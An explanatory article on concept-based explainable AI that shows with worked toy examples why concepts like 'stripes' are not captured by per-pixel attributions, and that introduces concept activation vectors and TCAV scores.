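# Concepts in explainable AI: human-defined abstractions and why they do not map onto single input features

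## What an input feature is and what a concept is

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a model's predictions understandable to people. Most of its methods explain a single prediction by giving a score to each number that went into the model. For a photograph those numbers are pixel values, and for a loan application they are the columns of a table. Concept-based explanation is a newer approach that explains predictions in words a person might use. For example, an explanation might be that a classifier labeled a photograph "zebra" partly because of the stripes. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work from 2017 to mid-2023, argues roughly that a map of the important pixels shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not what it is.

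### From pixels to a class score

An *input feature* is one number that a model receives. A computer stores three numbers for each pixel of a color photograph (red, green and blue), so a classifier given a 300-by-300-pixel photograph of a zebra receives 270,000 input features and no other information about the zebra.

A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the standard description, in which a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice of function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Suppose a neuron receives three neighboring gray pixels, with weights 1, −2 and 1. For brightness values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.5,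 which is also the output. For 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is −1.6, so the output is 0. This neuron is a crude detector of a dark line between two bright ones. In a real network, a training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's predictions with the correct labels and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

A layer's *activations* are the list of its neurons' outputs, which the next layer takes as inputs. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images when most of this research began, each neuron connects only to a small neighborhood of the previous layer, and many neurons at different places in the image share the same weights. A group of neurons that share weights is a *channel*. A layer w positions wide and h high, with c channels, has w × h × c activations. The final layer produces one number for each class, the *class score*. If "zebra" gets 11.2,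 "horse" 7.5 and "tiger" 6.1, the classifier chooses "zebra".

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split this chain in two by writing the whole model as f = g ∘ h. The function h turns an input into the activations of some layer, and g turns those activations into the output. The person explaining the model picks the layer.

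Last, the *gradient* is the list of rates at which the output changes with respect to each input. For the toy neuron and the first strip of pixels, raising the middle pixel by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.02, so the rate for that pixel is −2. The full gradient is (1, −2, 1). For the second strip, the output is 0 and stays 0 after any small change, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). A gradient therefore holds only for one input and small changes to it.

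The same works for a full network: one can compute how fast the "zebra" score changes as any one of the 270,000 input features changes, and many of the pixel maps in explainable AI come from exactly this calculation. One can also start partway along and compute how fast the score changes with the activations of a chosen layer. (Training uses gradients too, but there the thing that varies is the weights. An explanation leaves the weights alone.)

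### A concept as a function of the whole input

In explainable AI, a *concept* is a property people use to group inputs. Kůr and colleagues write it as a function c: X → [0,1], where X is the set of all possible inputs. The function takes a whole photograph and returns 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is present, and a number in between if it is partly present. For "stripes", a zebra gets 1 and a plain gray horse gets 0. An okapi, which has striped legs and a plain brown back, might get 0.3, though someone could reasonably argue for 0.5.

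The function c describes how people sort photographs and does not depend on any network. Kůr and colleagues define a separate function, the concept extractor e: Z → [0,1], which estimates the concept from a network's activations. Z is the set of possible activations at the chosen layer. For a photograph x, the extractor's estimate is e(h(x)), which is meant to be close to c(x). Much of the argument about concepts is about how to find e and what a close match would prove.

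The definition is also very permissive. The brightness of the top-left pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is a function from X to [0,1] and so qualifies as a concept, even though people don't group photographs by it. In tables, input features and concepts overlap in a useful way. Poeta and colleagues list the datasets on which researchers test concept methods, and for the tabular ones, such as the COMPAS data on criminal reoffending, the concepts are the attributes in the table. A person's age, for example, is both a number the model receives and something people talk about. In photographs, the input features are individual pixel values, which don't match the concepts people use. This is why nearly all the examples in this field are photographs.

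One can define a concept by its *extension* or its *intension*. The extension of "striped" is everything it applies to, including zebras, watermelons and many fabrics. The intension is the set of properties that make it apply. Freiesleben illustrates the difference with a metro, defined by pointing to every metro system on earth, and a tree, defined by conditions such as having a stem and growing roots. Defining a concept by its intension requires further concepts, such as stem and root, which also need defining.

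*Learning Visual Attributes* (Ferrari and Zisserman, 2007) gives an intension for "striped" in measurable terms. Its model first cuts an image into segments of uniform appearance. "Red" is a property of one segment, while "striped" depends on a pair of adjacent segments. At least one of the two must be long and hardly curved, and they must be nearly parallel and about equal in area, with their two colors alternating ABAB across the pattern. The colors can be any two that stay the same within the image, so zebra stripes are the special case of black and white.

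The function c captures a concept's extension (which images it applies to) but not its intension (why it applies to them). This might not matter much if we had every possible image, but we never do. If every striped thing in a collection is a zebra, then "striped" and "zebra" have the same extension in that collection, and we cannot distinguish the two concepts using only the sorted images.

Poeta and colleagues include a definition that combines extension and intension. It comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a record of which objects have which attributes. A formal concept pairs a group of objects with a group of attributes. The attributes are all those that the objects share, and the objects are all those that have every one of the attributes. For example, a collection might contain a zebra, a tiger and a horse, with the attributes "striped" and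 "four-legged". The striped objects are the zebra and the tiger, which also both have four legs, so "striped and four-legged" is a formal concept but "striped" alone is not. Adding a striped shirt would make "striped" a formal concept on its own, because the shirt has no legs. The concepts therefore depend on what else is in the collection, which is also true of trained networks.

### Two spaces and a map between them

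*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) describes the gap between pixels and concepts in terms of two vector spaces. (A vector space is, roughly, all the points one can reach by adding up amounts along a list of axes.) The axes of the first space, E_m, stand for the machine's numbers, both input features and activations. People work in a second space, E_h, whose axes stand for human concepts such as "striped" or "curly". An interpretation of a model is a function from E_m to E_h. For example, it might turn the numbers for a photograph into something like "very striped, not at all curly". If each concept value is a weighted sum of the machine's numbers, the paper calls this linear interpretability.

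Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this account is loose. Nobody knows the full set of human concepts, so nobody can list the axes of E_h. The map may fail for parts of E_m, and it will never reach every concept people have. They also do not argue that human concepts form a vector space, which is a strange assumption because doubling a pixel value makes sense, but it is hard to say what twice "striped" would be, or "striped" minus "curly". The account is still usable because no one has to build the whole of E_h. Kim and colleagues take one concept at a time, represent it with a set of example images, and look for the single corresponding *direction*, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, this amounts to finding one extractor e.

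Pixels and activations both belong to E_m, so an interpretation could start from either, and people who agree on everything above still disagree about which to use.

### Why there is no single definition

The function c specifies the form of a concept but does little to determine which functions count as concepts. Li's textbook chapter, *Detecting Concepts*, uses the broadest definition, which includes every kind of abstraction, from colors and objects to ideas. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note that definitions vary across the literature and define a concept as a notion that can be described in natural language, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear".

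Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, write that a precise definition is not easy and offer three properties to aim for instead:

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people take it to mean similar things. A patch of zebra hide passes, and a single pixel may well not.
- Coherency: the examples look like each other and unlike the examples of other concepts. All examples of "black and white striped" have black and white stripes.
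- Importance: the concept has to be present for the model to predict the class correctly.

They do not claim that the list is complete. Importance depends on a class and a classifier, while the other two depend on people.

Stripes could be important for "zebra" and unimportant for "fire engine". They could even be unimportant for "zebra" if the classifier relies on savanna grass instead.

Poeta and colleagues sort the field's uses of "concept" into four types. Only the symbolic concept is a "human-defined attribute or abstraction", and people usually mean this type when they talk about a zebra's stripes. An unsupervised concept basis is a cluster of samples that the network represents in similar ways, which a person may later label as striped. A prototype is a training example or part of one, such as the flank of a particular zebra. A textual concept is a phrase describing the class, such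 as "an animal with black and white stripes", and often comes from a language model. Their glossary covers all four types by defining a concept more broadly as a high-level abstraction that people can understand and that captures patterns in data.

Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a concept, and describes what concepts do. In their abstractional role, concepts apply to some things and not to others, and someone who has learned a concept can tell which, more or less competently. In their functional role, concepts enable people to do certain tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums she has never seen before, though she may have learned it only for positive numbers and not negative ones. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate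 about it, so "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago.

Freiesleben applies both roles to networks. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes how the concept affects the prediction. The function c captures only the first role.

The definitions differ in substance on whether a model has to *use* something for it to be a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues list importance as a requirement, while Kůr and colleagues leave it out of the definition and measure it separately. The second choice seems better for explaining models, because "stripes" can then be a concept even if a given zebra classifier ignores it, and experiments can test whether it does.

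The word "feature" is ambiguous. In work on feature attribution, where an explanation gives each input feature a score, a feature is an input. In work on the insides of networks, it is often something in a layer, such as a "feature map", which is the grid of activations from one channel. Lee and colleagues use "feature" for parts of the input image and "feature space" for the space of activations. They also quote a definition of concepts as "human-interpretable high-level features of the input data", which makes a concept a feature too.

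"Feature" has another sense in philosophy. In *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021) describe the classical theory of concepts, in which "bachelor" is defined by the features human, unmarried and male. They do not commit to this theory, but they still call properties like color, shape and weight features. "Unit" is also ambiguous, because Ghorbani and colleagues use it for concepts, while most work on networks uses it for a neuron or a channel. A reader who sees "feature" in a paper should first check whether it means a number going into the model or something the model computes.

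### Where the zebra came from

The zebra is older than the methods that made it famous. Around 1990 cognitive scientists were arguing about the symbol grounding problem: how can the symbols in a machine mean anything, if the only things that explain them are more symbols? One proposal was that some basic words get their meaning from perception and that other words get theirs by combination, and "zebra" served as the illustration. Someone who can already recognize horses and stripes could identify a zebra on first meeting one, knowing only that a zebra is a horse with stripes. (The Chinese word for "zebra" is built the same way, from "striped" and "horse".)

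Computer vision adopted a similar idea under the name "attributes". Ferrari and Zisserman pointed out that one can learn a lot about striped shirts from how a zebra's stripes deform. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) then used attributes specified by people to recognize kinds of animal for which the system had no training images. Its dataset, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. The values come from a table that Daniel Osherson and colleagues published in a cognitive science journal in 1991. They describe the kind of animal rather than the photograph, so a zebra half hidden behind a bush gets the same values as one in full view. Also in 2009, *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and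 colleagues) proposed that recognition systems should describe things as well as name them, and report a "spotty dog" where older systems would report a dog.

In the attribute papers, people first supply the concept "stripes", and the machine uses it to recognize "zebra". Kim and colleagues reversed this order by starting with a network that already recognizes zebras and measuring how sensitive its "zebra" score is to stripes. They may have had the attribute papers in mind, but a zebra is also an obvious example of a familiar animal that differs from its relatives in one visible property.

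Researchers disagree about where to look for a concept such as stripes in a trained classifier. Feature attribution rests on the view that scores for the input features are enough, since a person can see the stripes in a map of important pixels. Kim and colleagues treat the concept as a set of examples and search for a matching direction in the activations. Concept bottleneck models make "stripes" a named variable that the model has to predict before it predicts "zebra". Ghorbani and colleagues take the concepts from the network itself by grouping image patches that produce similar activations, and people then name the groups.

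## The view that input features are enough, and why no pixel carries "stripes"

A feature attribution for the 300-by-300-pixel zebra photograph is a list of 270,000 scores, one per input feature. People usually view these scores as a heat map over the picture.

There is a good case for explaining a classifier through its input features alone. They are everything it receives, so if it responds to stripes, it must work them out from those 270,000 numbers. Heat maps also take little preparation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, needed only a trained network and a photograph to make one, while testing for a concept like stripes usually requires collecting pictures of striped things first. Nor does anyone have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. Suppose a classifier recognizes zebras by a photographer's watermark. Someone who tests it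 for "stripes", "mane" and "grass" would never find out, but a heat map might show a bright patch in the corner. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, argue that heat maps are not enough, but they acknowledge that methods that test for concepts chosen in advance need labeled data, which limits their use for exploration.

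The explanation has trouble representing stripes because it gives one score per input feature, and stripes are a relation among many features.

### Gradient maps

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to the score. A deep network is not linear, but near any given photograph a linear function approximates its class score, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Each pixel has three color channels, so they keep the largest absolute gradient of the three. Computing the resulting map takes one backward pass through the network.

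They then used the maps to find objects, by feeding the brightest and darkest parts of each map to a color segmentation program and drawing a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest this gave an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on labels such as "zebra", with no information about where the zebra was. It is good evidence that gradients can locate the animal, but they can do that without showing which of its properties the network used.

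As with the toy neuron, a gradient can be zero even when a pixel matters. *Integrated gradients*, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by starting from a baseline, such as an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the real photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far that pixel moved. The scores then add up to the difference between the network's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline. (The literature calls this property completeness, a word that has a different meaning for sets of concepts.)

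The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that maps of raw gradients also tend to be noisy. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, computes gradients with respect to the channels of a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages each channel's gradients into one weight, takes the weighted sum of the channels' activations, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heat map with one value per position in that layer rather than one per input pixel.

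### Shapley values

The other main family of scores comes from game theory, where the question was how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Reveal the features to the model one at a time, in random order, and note how much the expected output changes when feature i arrives. The *Shapley value* of feature i is the average of that change over all orders. If v(S) is the expected output when the model knows only the features in the set S, and there are d features in all, then

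φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so in practice practitioners fill the gaps with values drawn from other data and average the outputs. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting scores SHAP values and justify them mainly with a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and a starting value must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

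### Two pixels

The smallest image that can have stripes has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. Suppose each is black (0) or white (1) with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and the image counts as striped if they differ. A model that detects stripes perfectly outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is 1 for (1,0) and (0,1) and 0 for (0,0) and (1,1). This function is called exclusive or (XOR).

Seeing only one pixel doesn't change the chance of stripes. If the first pixel is white, the second is still black half the time, so the chance stays at 1/2. Seeing both pixels is enough to tell whether the image has stripes.

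For the image (1,0), the expected output is 0.5 before either pixel is known, 0.5 after one of them and 1 after both. Each pixel therefore adds 0 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Shapley values thus show that both pixels matter equally, which some other measures fail to do. *Explaining the data or explaining a model* (2020) compares several measures on the same function, and the built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular tree-based learner, gave all the weight to one of the two features.

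But they don't show the relation. A second model, 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, simply gives a higher output for white on the left and for black on the right. The table gives the expected outputs of both models for the image (1,0).

| Pixels known | Stripe model | White-left model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the second model, each pixel adds 0.25 regardless of the order in which the pixels are added, so the Shapley values are again 0.25 and 0.25. The two models get the same explanation for this image, but for its mirror image, (0,1), the stripe model outputs 1 and the white-left model outputs 0. Explaining the mirror image as well could distinguish the models, but their outputs for that image already differ.

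*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general result. It covers methods whose scores add up to the change in the output and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. For model classes about as rich as neural networks, such methods can end up doing no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This doesn't make every heat map worthless, but people can't rely on the uniqueness theorem to guarantee that the right scores will reveal what the model does.

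The scores also depend on the baseline image used for comparison. For the same stripe model and the same image (1,0), integrated gradients give the white pixel 1 and the black pixel 0 from an all-black baseline, but give each pixel 0.25 from a mid-gray one. A black pixel does not change between a black baseline and the image, so it always gets a score of 0. This makes a black baseline awkward for explaining an image of a zebra, where black pixels form part of the stripes.

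Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, the path from it, or what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically. They recommend that papers report these assumptions along with the heat map, not that researchers give up on attribution.

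### Four pixels, and why gray is a problem

In a row of four pixels, (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1) are both striped, with black and white swapped. Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is plain gray.

Suppose someone tries to detect stripes with a linear score, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and accepts every row that scores above some threshold. A linear score has the property that the score of an average is the average of the scores. If both striped rows score above the threshold, the gray row must too. So no choice of weights accepts both striped rows and rejects gray, and the same argument works for a row of any length and its negative. In the terms of Kim and colleagues, "striped" is not a linear function of the machine's numbers if those numbers are pixels. (It may still be close to linear in the activations of a later layer, which is a separate question.)

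The information is all there in the pixels, though, and a simple non-linear function can get it out. Multiply the row by the filter (1, −1, 1, −1), add up the results and square the sum:

- For (1,0,1,0) the sum is 2 and its square is 4.
- For (0,1,0,1) the sum is −2 and its square is also 4.
- For gray the sum is 0 and its square is 0.

Squaring removes the sign, which was the only difference between the two striped rows. So the people who defend input features are right that the pixels contain all the information needed to detect stripes, but a detector has to use all the pixels at once.

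This filter only handles stripes one pixel wide. For stripes two pixels wide, the row might be (1,1,0,0) or, shifted by one pixel, (0,1,1,0). The filter (1,1,−1,−1) gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second, so on its own it would miss the shifted stripes. A second filter, (1,−1,−1,1), gives 0 and −2. Squaring both responses and adding them gives 4 for each row, and also for the two remaining shifts, (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,0,1). Gray still gets 0. Adelson and Bergen, in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, used pairs of filters in this way to model how people see motion, but their filters covered time as well as space.

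For the four-pixel detector's first filter and the row (1,0,1,0), we can compute each pixel's Shapley value by replacing unknown pixels with random black or white ones. The expected squared response is 1 when no pixels are known, still 1 when any one pixel is known, and then 1.5, 2.5 and 4 as the others are revealed. A pixel therefore adds 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on whether it is revealed first, second, third or last, and its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.75. All four pixels get the same score, as do the four pixels of (0,1,0,1), so the heat map of a perfectly striped row is a solid block of one color.

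### The same thing in a table

Tabular data has the same problem. Body-mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters. Someone who weighs 81 kg has a BMI of 25.0 at a height of 1.80 m, the usual threshold for being overweight, but a BMI of 20.25 at 2.00 m, well within the normal range. No function of weight alone can distinguish these two people, so "overweight" depends on both weight and height, just as "striped" depends on more than one pixel.

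If a model outputs BMI and we explain the shorter person's result using the taller person as the baseline, attribution assigns the whole difference of 4.75 to height and zero to weight. This correctly explains how the two people differ, but it would be a poor answer to a patient who asked whether their weight had anything to do with the result.

Still, the defenders of input features have a much stronger case with tabular data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, write that raw inputs are the natural basis for an explanation when there are few of them and each means something. They object to raw inputs mainly for data like images, where people think in terms of strokes, textures and shapes. A person can discuss a score for "height" with a doctor, and if BMI matters, one can compute it and add it as a column.

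Adding BMI has a drawback, because the table then has two columns, weight and BMI, that rise and fall together. When two features carry nearly the same information, a training algorithm can rely on either, and small accidents of training decide which. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no importance ranking can then reflect each model faithfully, stay the same when someone retrains the model, and put every feature in order, all at once. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this sense. They propose averaging the scores over 25 or more trained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable.

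A tie between weight and BMI is reasonable to report, and it arguably means that the model uses something like "body size" and the choice of column is an accident. Their result concerns rankings over a whole dataset, mostly with tabular data, so it doesn't directly apply to a heat map of one photograph. But neighboring pixels are also strongly correlated, so similar problems probably come up there sometimes.

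### Where, not what

Poeta and colleagues complain that pixel maps show where in an image a classifier responds, but not what it responds to there. This complaint has been common for years, and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) contains a more recent version. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heat map highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the color or the shape of these parts mattered. In another example, a classifier puts three faces in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heat maps highlight the eyes. A closer analysis suggests that the classifier responded to large irises in the child, to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the younger adult, and to wrinkles in the oldest person.

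A bright patch on a zebra's flank would fit a classifier that uses stripes about as well as one that uses strong contrast, short fur or the curve of the belly. The solid block from the four-pixel example shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

A person who looks at the photograph and sees stripes in the bright patch is supplying the concept themselves. This must often lead to the right answer, since stripes are the most noticeable thing about a zebra's flank, but nothing in the heat map would reveal a wrong guess.

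To test how well people do in practice, Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They showed people explanations of predictions on pictures with the border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be right half the time.

People shown heat maps from integrated gradients recognized the border's influence in 53.7% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 49.7% of the cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With Achtibat and colleagues' method, which adds example images for parts of the network, they were 89.1% and 72.6%. The people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%. Kim and colleagues had earlier found similar problems with heat maps of photographs that carried captions.

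Pixel maps did badly here, but the results are not quite evidence that they show "where, not what". A border has a fixed place in the picture, so a map that clearly showed where the evidence lay should have been enough. At least part of the problem seems to be that people find these maps hard to read. Participants were also told which artifact to look for, which is more help than most users of an explanation would get.

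### Grouping the pixels

If single pixels are too small, one can score patches instead. LIME, an earlier method that Lundberg and Lee describe, divides the photograph into patches of similar-looking adjacent pixels, called superpixels. It then "removes" a patch by replacing it with the average of its neighbors, and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

The two-pixel stripe model gives a mathematical argument for groups. Suppose the image has two white pixels, and "removing" a pixel turns it black. If both pixels are black, the output is 0. Restoring either white pixel alone makes the image striped and raises the output to 1, but restoring both leaves it at 0. The pixels' contributions, a and b, would therefore have to satisfy a = 1, b = 1 and a + b = 0, which is impossible. Whatever values we choose, the errors add up to at least 2. Adding a third contribution of −2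 for the pair as a group removes all the errors.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for larger functions. When a model's prediction has to be a sum of one term per feature, its error on certain simple functions has a minimum that, in the paper's calculations, grows exponentially with the number of features. A model with a term for each suitable group of features can have zero error. The theorems apply to models built as sums and not directly to heat maps of existing networks, but the obstacle is the same in both cases.

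In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) point out that a pixel may have no effect on its own because its neighbors are enough to keep a filter active, so it can score near zero even though the patch as a whole matters. They use the *Owen value*, a form of the Shapley value that first divides the credit among groups of pixels and then divides each group's share among its members. It also needs far fewer runs of the model.

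Zhou and colleagues stress that the results depend heavily on how one groups the pixels. A regular grid cuts objects apart. The standard superpixel algorithm groups pixels that are close together and similar in color, which seems particularly unsuited to zebras. In a close-up, it could put each stripe in its own group, so no group would contain the striped pattern. Zhou and colleagues' method starts from detected edges, but a zebra's flank is full of edges, so it might not do better.

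Even if the grouping works perfectly and puts the whole flank in one group, the score still applies to a region of the image. Replacing that region with gray removes the stripes, the fur, the contrast and the belly's outline all at once, so the score cannot isolate the effect of the stripes.

### Scoring the relation itself

Another reply is that attribution should report interactions between features as well as a score for each one. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) splits each SHAP value into the feature's own main effect and its pairwise interaction effects with other features.

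This works very well for two pixels. The interaction is the output with both pixels known, minus the two expected outputs with only one pixel known, plus the expected output with neither known. For the stripe model and the image (1,0), it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Each pixel gets half of that, 0.25, which is its entire Shapley value, so both main effects are zero. For the white-left model, the interaction is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0, so each pixel's Shapley value is all main effect. The two models had identical explanations before, but now have different ones.

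*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a case where the same kind of help would be useful. The function is x₁ + 2x₂x₃, each feature averages zero, and the input is (1,1,1). All three Shapley values are equal, although a small change in x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of the same change in x₁. The paper proposes giving x₂ and x₃ a joint score.

The reply gets weaker as the number of pixels grows. For the four-pixel detector and the row (1,0,1,0), each of the six pairs of pixels has an interaction of 0.5, and there are no main effects. These numbers account for the output exactly, but they are again all the same, and it takes some thought to get from them to "stripes". A photograph with 270,000 input features has about 36 billion pairs.

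Pairs of inputs may not be enough either. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) consider a function of three black-or-white inputs that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing any two inputs still leaves a 1/2 chance that the output is 1. Some interaction indices, including the one from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), correctly give every pair a score of zero, so a reader who looks only at pairs misses the three-way effect. Others spread that effect over the pairs and give each of them 1/4 or −1/4, which suggests pairwise effects that don't exist. The theorem covers only this function, as Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge.

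*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes scores that include interactions among pairs, triples and larger sets of features, up to any chosen size. Scores that include all sizes reproduce the function exactly, but they can require up to 2ᵈ terms for d features. For a photograph, such an explanation would be far harder to read than the network.

### Scoring concepts instead of pixels

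The last reply is to treat concepts as the features and compute importance scores for them in the usual way, an option that Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. Suppose a model computes two values, "striped" and "horse-shaped", and multiplies them to get "zebra". If each is 1 in half of all photographs, independently of the other, then for a zebra the expected output is 0.25 with neither known, 0.5 with one and 1 with both. Each concept gets a Shapley value of 0.375. People can understand this explanation because it scores concepts they already use, but the scores still don't show that the model multiplies the two values.

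Achtibat and colleagues do something similar with the channels inside a network. They build on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and passes it backward, layer by layer. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its sum. For the first strip of pixels, the toy neuron's sum was 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.8, so if it receives a relevance of 3, it passes back 1.8, −0.4 and 1.6. Achtibat and colleagues block all the channels in a layer except one, so that the heat map shows only the relevance that passed through that channel. Then they collect the images for which the channel was most relevant, and a person looks for what the images have in common.

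For the northern flicker, this produced separate maps for channels that they labeled "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and the dotted texture mattered most. They also looked at a photograph of a safe, where an ordinary heat map highlighted a watermarked band across the middle. The channels behind that band responded to white strokes in written characters. One of them also helped the network recognize whistles and mops, because many of those photographs had similar watermarks. The same channel had a legitimate use in detecting a puma's whiskers. Probably nobody would have thought to test for "white strokes" in advance, so this is a success for exploratory attribution.

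It also means giving up the claim that scores for input features are enough, since the useful scores here belong to channels. The words "dots" and "red spot" come from Achtibat and colleagues' own reading of the sample images, a reading they describe as subjective. Another person could describe the same images as "speckled feathers". One can avoid naming concepts after the fact by choosing a word first and then collecting pictures that go with it.

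## The view that a concept is a set of examples, found as a direction

Most people would struggle to state what makes a pattern striped, but they could easily pick out thirty striped photographs. Kim and colleagues build on this ability by defining a concept with example images, which don't have to come from the network's training data. They call the direction that corresponds to the concept in a layer's activations a *concept activation vector* (CAV), and the whole method Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

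### From pictures to a direction

To test whether stripes matter to a trained network's classification of zebras, a researcher needs three sets of images: striped things, random photographs and zebras. The researcher picks a layer, feeds in the striped and random images, and records that layer's activations for each image. For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues flatten the w × h × c grid of activations into a single vector.

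Next they train a linear classifier, again a weighted sum with a threshold, to distinguish the two groups of activations. With two units, the boundary between the groups is a line, and with more units it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional version of a line. The classifier's weights form a vector perpendicular to this boundary. The CAV for "striped" is this vector, pointed toward the striped side and scaled to length 1.

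Suppose the layer has only two units. Striped images produce activations of (5, 4) on average, and random images produce (1, 1). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the random average from the striped one, which gives (4, 3). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV, (0.8, 0.6). The boundary halfway between the averages is the line 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 3.9. An image with activations (4, 3) scores 5.0, which is above 3.9, so it falls on the striped side. An image with activations (2, 1) scores 2.2 and falls on the other side.

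Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) say in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that Kim and colleagues' own code fits a classifier instead of subtracting averages. They recommend subtraction when the goal is a stable direction, and cite a measurement in which subtraction was about 46 times faster. The choice can also affect the result, since *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives cases in which the vector perpendicular to a classifier's boundary produces arbitrary TCAV scores.

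### From a direction to a score

The zebra photographs come in at this point. For each one, Kim and colleagues ask how fast the "zebra" score would change if the activations moved slightly along the CAV. As before, h turns an image x into the activations of the chosen layer. Write gₖ for the rest of the network, from those activations to the score for class k, and v for the CAV. The *conceptual sensitivity* of the image is then

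S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x)) ] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v.

Here ∇gₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is a directional derivative. A pixel map uses the same kind of calculation, with one pixel at a time in place of a concept.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity. If Xₖ is the set of images labeled k,

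TCAV = |{x ∈ Xₖ : S(x) > 0}| / |Xₖ|.

Here are four zebra photographs in the two-unit layer, with the CAV (0.8, 0.6):

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | yes |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This means that a small step in the striped direction would raise the "zebra" score for three of the four photographs, not that stripes account for 75% of that score.

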